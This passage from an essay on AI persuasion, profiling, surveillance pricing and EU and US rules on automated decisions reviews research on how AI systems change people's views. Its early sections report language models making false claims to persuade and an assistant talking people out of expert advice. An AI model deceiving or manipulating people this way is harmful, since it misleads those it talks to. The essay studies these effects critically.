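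A much larger study published in the same year, however, found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in Science, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the model received the person's opinion and reasons for it. In the other two, the researchers trained models using people's opinions, reasons and demographic details. Personalised models moved opinions only 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale than models with no personal data, and no kind of personalisation added more than one point.

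The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 81.2% figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of arguing against GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with personal information to GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a range of uncertainty from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. Leaving out ties, the personalised version would beat the plain one about 60% of the time, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%.

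That range is wide because each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. A study that small can't distinguish a useless profile from a very useful one. The British study was large enough to detect a gain of less than half a point.

The studies also differed in how much the models could write, which could matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to be selective, and they suspect that personal data helped it choose which issues to raise. The models in the British study could write at length. Personal data may help less when a model has room for ten arguments and doesn't have to pick the one a person would like best. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

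Information made more difference than personalisation in the British study. A model told simply to be persuasive had an effect of 8.3 points, which rose to 10.6 when it was told to use plenty of facts and evidence. The facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI beat debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better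 than debaters they had coached. The AI also beat the fundraisers at raising real money. Participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations. A single conversation is therefore a poor way to control what someone believes, although it could still win a donation, a sale or a vote the next day.

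These experiments also don't fit the definition of manipulation neatly. An AI that openly argues for a policy with true facts is persuading people, however effective it is, but one that makes false claims is deceiving them, which Susser and colleagues count as a kind of manipulation. People who talked to the AI in the 2026 experiments could barely tell when it was making things up. The manipulation there exploited what people didn't know about the subject and required no record of their behaviour. Telling people that they are reading an AI's work may not protect them either, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026).

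### When tailoring helps and when it backfires

Personal data can make an AI less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city that was planning flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an AI assistant then argued against them. For some participants it explained its points through their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it was also warm, with praise and emojis. The plain assistant was the most persuasive. In every version, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the AI. Announcing "Let me explain it based on your background" is a clumsy way to tailor an argument, and a subtler way might have worked better.

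Yazan and colleagues also describe four earlier experiments on political chatbots. In three of them, every participant received personalised answers, and personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. The fourth included people who received answers that weren't personalised, and found no significant difference. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recounts a well-known study in which conversations tailored to people's own conspiracy beliefs weakened those beliefs by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. This is strong evidence that such conversations work, but it doesn't show that a company needs a profile of someone to tailor them, since people can tell the AI what they believe.

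*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites some experiments that favour tailoring. Messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or political outlook were more persuasive than unmatched ones, and affected how much people were willing to pay for a product. *Annie, Are You Okay?* suggests that results may differ between studies because of the kind of decision and the contents of the profile. That is likely, because knowing a person's age is little help in arguing with them about school uniforms, while a record of their past purchases may be very useful for choosing which shoes to show them.

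Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a language model on five consecutive days. Some talked to a model with access to their earlier conversations, some to one with a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, and the rest to one with no prior information about them. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they revealed about themselves. A system that gets people to reveal more could build a better profile of them for later use, even if it is no more persuasive at first.

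None of these studies tests the case critics fear most, in which a company with years of behavioural records chooses when to send a message as well as what it says. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could tell when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and said the research was not for targeting advertisements. An experiment that gives a model six demographic facts and measures opinions about uniforms can't show what an advertiser could do if it knew how people were feeling. The companies that could test this have little reason to publish the results. The evidence so far counts against the idea that a profile makes someone much more persuasive in an argument, but much less against the idea that it helps a seller find people when they are vulnerable.

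### Prices set by profile

A company can also use a profile to make money from people without changing their minds. It can charge two people different prices for the same product because of what it knows about them, a practice critics call surveillance pricing (Schwartz, 2026, *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, Electronic Frontier Foundation).

Suppose a shop sells a phone case that costs it $8. Of 2,000 shoppers, half would pay up to $30 and half up to $20. With a single price, the shop does best at $20, where it makes a profit of 2,000 × $12 = $24,000. If it can tell the two groups apart and charge each its limit, it makes 1,000 × $22 + 1,000 × $12 = $34,000. The same people buy the same cases, and the extra $10,000 comes from the 1,000 shoppers who now pay $10 more.

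Now suppose that 1,500 of the shoppers would pay 30 dollars and 500 would pay only 20. The best single price is then 30 dollars, which earns 33,000, and 500 people go without. A shop with profiles would still charge the others 30 dollars but sell to those 500 for 20, so 500 more people would get a phone case and nobody would pay more. Personal prices can therefore help customers who can't pay much, as student discounts do. Whether they help depends on how many customers of each kind there are, and the shop won't choose personal prices in order to help these customers.

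In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings about companies that sell pricing tools. They had at least 250 clients, including grocers and clothes shops. Their tools could use a customer's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket. In one hypothetical example, a shop shows new parents more expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results. The staff used hypothetical examples partly to protect business secrets, and they did not measure how often customers had paid more.

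Nearly two years later, public evidence is still limited, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit in which Californian prosecutors accused it of showing customers lower prices in its car parks than inside its shops. A San Francisco news outlet found that hotel booking sites offered the same New York rooms for less when its reporter's browser appeared to be in Phoenix. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged more when a customer's phone battery was low. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

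Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed bans on surveillance pricing without waiting for these questions to be answered. New Jersey's ban covers groceries and applies to data from shop cameras and sensors as well as from the web, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also stopped shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year. Seattle followed in October, and in November New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for fines of up to 1,000 dollars per violation. New York State's legislature passed a broader bill in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. It would forbid prices based on data that a company could trace to a person or device, but allow loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as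 teachers, as Godoy (2026) explains in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*. Exceptions like these preserve some of the benefit to the 500 shoppers, though a shop could also raise its ordinary price and call everything below it a discount.

Pricing by profile is usually hidden, but it isn't clearly manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it. A woman with a dying phone who accepts an expensive ride home may be deciding sensibly, since the alternative is being stranded. The company exploits her situation, not a weakness in how she decides. She can still object that the price is unfair and that she had no way of knowing others would pay less. This is a strong complaint, and it doesn't depend on companies controlling people's minds, since a company can do this harm with an accurate prediction alone.

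### Ten thousand extra sales

Small effects on behaviour can still be worth a lot of money to a company. Suppose a firm advertises to 10 million people, and targeting raises the share who buy from 1.0% to 1.1%, or from 100,000 people to 110,000. If targeting didn't put anybody off, 10,000 people bought because of it, and the other 9,990,000 (99.9%) did what they would have done anyway. At a profit of 20 dollars per sale, the firm earns an extra 200,000 dollars.

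If 100,000 people would have bought anyway and targeting adds another 10,000, the firm gains 10% more buyers, which is far from Zuboff's "certainty". The firm also can't tell afterwards whom it influenced, because any given buyer has only a one in eleven chance of having bought because of the targeting. No customer could prove in court that the firm had steered her, and a regulator enforcing a rule such as the European Union's ban on manipulative AI would struggle to identify the customers who were steered.

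The firm knows that targeting works only because it can experiment. To distinguish 1.1% from 1.0% with the reliability researchers usually want, it would have to compare two groups of about 160,000 people each. A large platform can do that in an afternoon, but a consumer group or university rarely can without the platform's help. Yeung observes that a single hypernudge can reach millions of people at once, and this scale is also one reason outsiders find its effect hard to check.

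Critics who worry about democracy don't have to show that companies can control individuals. An election can be decided by a few thousand votes, so a message that moves one voter in a thousand could change the result if the other side had nothing similar. But rival campaigns often have similar messages, and the effects partly cancel out. Influence on this scale also isn't new or automatically wrong. A truthful television advertisement for a vaccine may change what thousands of people do, and few would object. To show that targeting wrongs a population, critics also have to show that the influence is hidden or relies on false claims, or that one side has far more of it than its opponents can counter.

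AI could make that last condition easier to meet. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that even if everyone could use equally persuasive systems, the companies that build them would still decide which positions their models will argue for. A company whose assistant answers questions for a billion people could shift opinion slightly in one direction every day without knowing anything about them. Critics of behavioural tracking would miss this, because the company's power would come from the number of people it reaches rather than the data it holds on them.

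Objections based on autonomy, such as Susser and colleagues', are about individuals, and a small average effect doesn't answer them. The 10,000 extra buyers might each have bought a pair of socks, or they might be people with a gambling problem who lost a month's wages after a free bet arrived at the right moment. Either campaign would show the same rise from 1.0% to 1.1%. To tell them apart, someone would need the firm's records to see who the extra buyers were likely to be and what happened to them afterwards.

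## Repairing, limiting or refusing prediction about people

If a regulator got those records, it might find that many of the extra sales were bets by people with a gambling problem. It could make the firm leave these people off its mailing list, ban advertisers from using profiles in this way, or stop companies from forecasting individual customers' behaviour at all. People will want to repair a system if they blame its design, or forbid a particular use if they blame that use. Refusal appeals mainly to those who, like the pessimists in Brown's division, think no revision can fix such systems.

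### Better proxies, audits and a say for the people scored

The American health-care algorithm that used costs as a proxy for medical need shows the value of repair. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues exposed the flaw in 2019 and worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as costs. The new version reduced the difference in health between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. Simply abandoning the program would not have got extra care to the patients it had overlooked.

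An audit like this needs access to the files, and companies can easily avoid a legal duty to publish one. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers judge for themselves whether their software is covered.

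An auditor also has to choose a measure of fairness. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in one district and 20% in another, and in both districts a lender's rule catches half of the future defaulters and is right about half of the people it refuses. Out of 1,000 applicants in the first district, it refuses 100, including 50 of the 900 who would have repaid, or 5.6%. Out of 1,000 in the second, it refuses 200, including 100 of the 800 who would have repaid, or 12.5%. Refusals are equally accurate in both districts, but a reliable borrower in the second is more than twice as likely to be refused. As long as default rates differ, no useful rule that wrongly refuses some people can equalize the share of defaulters it catches, the share of its refusals that are correct and the share of reliable borrowers it refuses. The same difficulty arises with COMPAS, whose false alarm rates differ for Black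 and white defendants.

The people affected can help to make such choices. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a simple model of how they would choose where a delivery should go, and the models' choices were combined by a vote. This method distributed food more equitably than the staff's past choices had, without losing efficiency. Borrowers could help a lender decide how many wrongful refusals to accept in order to avoid one default. But the charity's participants broadly wanted the same thing, whereas the lender would have to give up some profit.

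Consent is a less promising repair. Someone who needs a loan or a job can't easily say no, and one person's consent doesn't cover the other people whom that person's data helps to predict.

Repair would have prevented much of the harm that critics describe, including most of what happened in Michigan. Its main difficulty is that it leaves the scoring in place. A lender can make its score fairer by moving mistakes from one district to another, and still refuse people because of what others did, at a threshold it chose for profit. Critics who object to refusing people on that basis need a remedy other than repair.

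### The uses that the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, forbids a list of practices, and the first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The bans are narrower than their usual names suggest. The ban on manipulation, in the wording published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Another covers AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

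A slyly targeted campaign that sold 10,000 pairs of socks would therefore be legal, but sending free bets timed to reach gamblers who are trying to stop might be illegal. The regulator might not have to identify which gamblers the message swayed, because likely harm is enough.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments. It covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to people being treated badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, goes through the European Commission's examples. For example, a welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse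 or from the claimant's internet connection. The ban can apply even when an official makes the final decision, if the score played a large enough part.

Rouvroy's insurer, which cancels a policy because the customer stays up watching films, would probably break this rule. The lender would not, because credit scoring from relevant financial data falls outside the ban. The Act classes such scoring as high-risk, so it is legal but subject to rules on data, transparency and human oversight.

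The Act also forbids AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Because the ban covers only predictions made solely on that basis, a program like COMPAS, which also uses past offences, would probably be classed as high-risk instead of forbidden. The ban makes an exception for software that helps an investigator assess whether someone took part in a crime, if the assessment is already based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. This protects people from suspicion based only on resemblance, as Jorgensen would want. But she would also object to many of the traits that a court could still use alongside a criminal record.

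The EU's AI Act bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites the weak science behind such systems and the imbalance of power at work and in education. If the science improved, only the imbalance of power would still justify the ban. The ban is limited to work and education, so a shop may still use similar software on its customers if it complies with other laws.

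None of these bans has been softened so far. In 2026 the EU added new ones, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The same reform postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The lender therefore has another 16 months to comply.

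The bans are hard to judge because there has been little enforcement. Regulators have been able to enforce the ban on social scoring since August 2025, but FPF knew of no action under it when it published its analysis. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and each case needs its own assessment. A ban may deter companies even if nobody has tested it in court, but it is hard to know how many.

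### A right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers many predictions that the AI Act does not ban. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

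Lenders seemed able to avoid the EU's restriction on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to question, since the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA hadn't refused her the loan. The court described scoring much as critics do, as assigning people to groups and predicting their conduct from the group's, but it treated this as a reason for safeguards and didn't condemn the practice.

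*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a phone company that refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a meaningful explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that handing over a formula wasn't enough. An explanation could instead show how different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could tell its applicant that without last year's missed payment, her predicted risk would have been 12%, below the 15% threshold. She could then check whether she really missed the payment. This comes fairly close to Habermas's demand for reasons that people can dispute, although she can dispute only her own data and not the lender's threshold.

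Article 22 is also broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it applies however simple the software is. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Michigan's unemployment-fraud system might therefore have fallen outside the Act, but Article 22 could have covered the accusations it made without an official's review.

A human who approves the software's output without properly reviewing it doesn't satisfy the law. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the case of four Uber drivers whose accounts the company shut down after its software flagged possible fraud. For three of them, a Dutch court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human involvement. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software.

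These protections may soon weaken. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise that kept the prohibition but would let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Uber could then argue more easily that it needed automated fraud detection. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki, employers could also resist requests for personal data from workers seeking evidence for a dispute. Six other Uber drivers had used such requests to find out how the company's systems affected their pay and ratings.

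EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Article 22 and the two judgments therefore still applied unchanged in early December. The governments' text would also reduce the role of consent. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads it as letting companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking. People would keep a right to object in certain cases, but noyb doesn't consider this a real safeguard.

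### Warehouse quotas in California

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states regulate particular kinds of measurement. California's AB 701, in force since 2022, requires employers at large warehouses to tell workers in writing about every quota and what happens if they miss it. Employers can't punish a worker for missing a quota she wasn't told about, or one that prevented her from taking her breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. If she thinks a quota prevented any of these things, she can demand her own speed data for the past 90 days.

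To average 290 items an hour over eight working hours, the worker who scans 300 an hour needs 2,320 items. These take her 464 minutes, which leaves 16 to spare. Three six-minute trips to the toilet would put her below target. The law would protect her in that case, but it wouldn't oblige her manager to excuse time lost to the jammed conveyor.

In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, alleging that two warehouses had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers' performance over a long period, relative to the rest of the site. If so, a worker can't know at the start of a shift how fast she has to work, because that depends on how fast her colleagues work. A law against hidden quotas can protect her only if courts count such comparisons as quotas.

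### What the rules take from the critics

Lawmakers have mostly acted on complaints about bad evidence, hidden influence and the lack of a hearing. They have shown much less interest in whether an institution's aim is good. The lender has to explain its score but not why profit should decide who gets a loan, the question Horkheimer and Weizenbaum cared about most. California's law is a partial exception because it puts health and rest ahead of speed. No rule tries to prevent value capture, and it is hard to imagine one that could.

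The rules also protect individuals better than groups. The AI Act bans systems that infer sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces, so a company couldn't sell Wang and Kosinski's network for that purpose. The ban doesn't cover Mühlhoff's platform, which makes the same inference from likes and group memberships. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive information such as sexual orientation, but a user who never learns of the inference is unlikely to complain about it.

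### Refusing to build or use such systems

Some people who think laws like these leave the worst of the problem untouched argue against building predictive systems, or against using them on people. Near the end of *Atlas of AI*, Crawford calls for refusing AI where it encourages injustice. She rejects the proposal to democratise AI so that its benefits don't go only to the powerful, comparing it to democratising weapons manufacturing to bring about peace. She argues that if a technology concentrates power by design, giving more people access to it won't spread that power.

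The comparison suits the "terrorist credit score", which existed to pick out people for suspicion, much better than it suits a hospital's warning that a patient is getting worse. A refugee would gain little from a copy of the score. But wider access can shift power a little. A tenants' group, for example, could use a language model to find out which landlords evict most often, although it still wouldn't have the landlords' files on tenants.

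*Resisting AI* (2022), by Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that AI suits governments that are cutting services, because it ranks people for whatever is left and makes the shortage look like a technical matter. McQuillan borrows the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's idea of a "state of exception", in which the law withdraws its protection from people. Someone denied benefits by an AI system may have broken no rule and have nowhere to appeal. McQuillan thinks that excluding people in this way lends itself to fascist politics, and wants mutual aid and councils of workers and local people to take over decisions that institutions now give to software.

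His account of scarcity is persuasive, since a score makes it easier to administer a shortage than to question it. But the claim about the law is too sweeping, because in 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that looked for likely welfare fraud, for violating human rights. Dutch parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud had also suffered from a harsh rule that could make them repay everything over a small mistake, and removing the risk profiles would have left that rule in place.

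Mühlhoff shares the distrust of technical fixes but doesn't go as far. Mühlhoff's *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025) calls for democratic regulation and collective responsibility, which could lead to a ban on a system or strict conditions on its use. Leaving that choice to voters is consistent with the manifesto's politics but gives them little help in deciding.

### What would replace the score

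An institution that stops using prediction still has to choose whom to help, unless it can help everybody. Suppose a council can send a housing adviser to 100 of 1,000 families, and 60 of the 1,000 will be evicted without a visit. A predictive model picks 100 families, including 22 of the 60. The council could instead use a published rule, such as visiting families who are two months behind with the rent. If 150 families met that condition, including 27 of the 60, and the council visited them in order of application until it had made its 100 visits, it would reach about 18 of the 60. It could also hold a lottery, let its officials choose, or expand the service to visit all 1,000 families.

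Suppose a visit costs 500 dollars and prevents half of the evictions that would otherwise happen among the households visited, and each eviction costs the council 10,000 dollars in emergency housing.

| How the council chooses | Visits | Evictions prevented | Net effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive score | 100 | 11 | +$60,000 |
| Rationing by rent arrears | 100 | 9 | +$40,000 |
| Lottery | 100 | 3 | −$20,000 |
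| Universal provision | 1,000 | 30 | −$200,000 |
| Officials' discretion | 100 | Unknown | Unknown |

Rationing does nearly as well as the score in this example, and a family that misses out can see why and correct a mistake in its rent account. The council would still measure people, but it wouldn't predict what they will do. But a family one month behind, with a sick father and no savings, gets nothing. Some tenants might also pay their rent late to qualify.

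A lottery treats the families most equally and requires no profiles, but it wastes most of the visits. It makes more sense when nobody can tell who needs help most, or when people's claims are about equal. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in its public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nearly 90,000 signed up, and the state drew names. Researchers could then compare winners with losers to find out what the insurance did. The council could use a lottery in the same way to learn which families its visits help, which it can't learn from a forecast of eviction. It would have to keep records to do so, and it might well be tempted to use the results to build a better score.

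Visiting every family prevents nearly three times as many evictions as using the score to choose 100, and nobody has to prove that they are poor or risky enough. It costs the council an extra 260,000 dollars to keep 19 more families in their homes, or about 13,700 dollars each. That may be worth paying, especially as the table leaves out what an eviction does to a family. McQuillan's complaint applies here, because a council with a good way to choose 100 families may never discuss whether to pay to visit the other 900.

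Officials could notice the sick father, but the evidence on professional judgement suggests they would often choose worse than a simple rule. They might also favour the families who complain most effectively. A people's council would face the same problem, since it would have to read 1,000 files or adopt its own rule. A sensible compromise would be to allocate 90 of the visits by arrears and let officials give the other ten, with written reasons, to families the rule had missed.

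Loans are a harder case because the lender has to get its money back. A lottery among applicants would give some loans to people very likely to default while turning away others almost certain to repay. Leaving the decision to loan officers would again let their moods affect it. Published rules, such as requiring no missed payments in two years, would work tolerably well, and many lenders used them before they had statistical models.

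Universal provision can make sense if the public pays for the losses. Lending to all 100 applicants with a 20% risk would cost the lender 5,000 dollars overall, while the borrowers would gain a total of 25,000 dollars, based on the earlier figures for a loan's value to a borrower. The scheme would stop making sense if the promise of a loan attracted many people who couldn't repay. The government would have to count defaults to detect this, but it could do so without scoring applicants.
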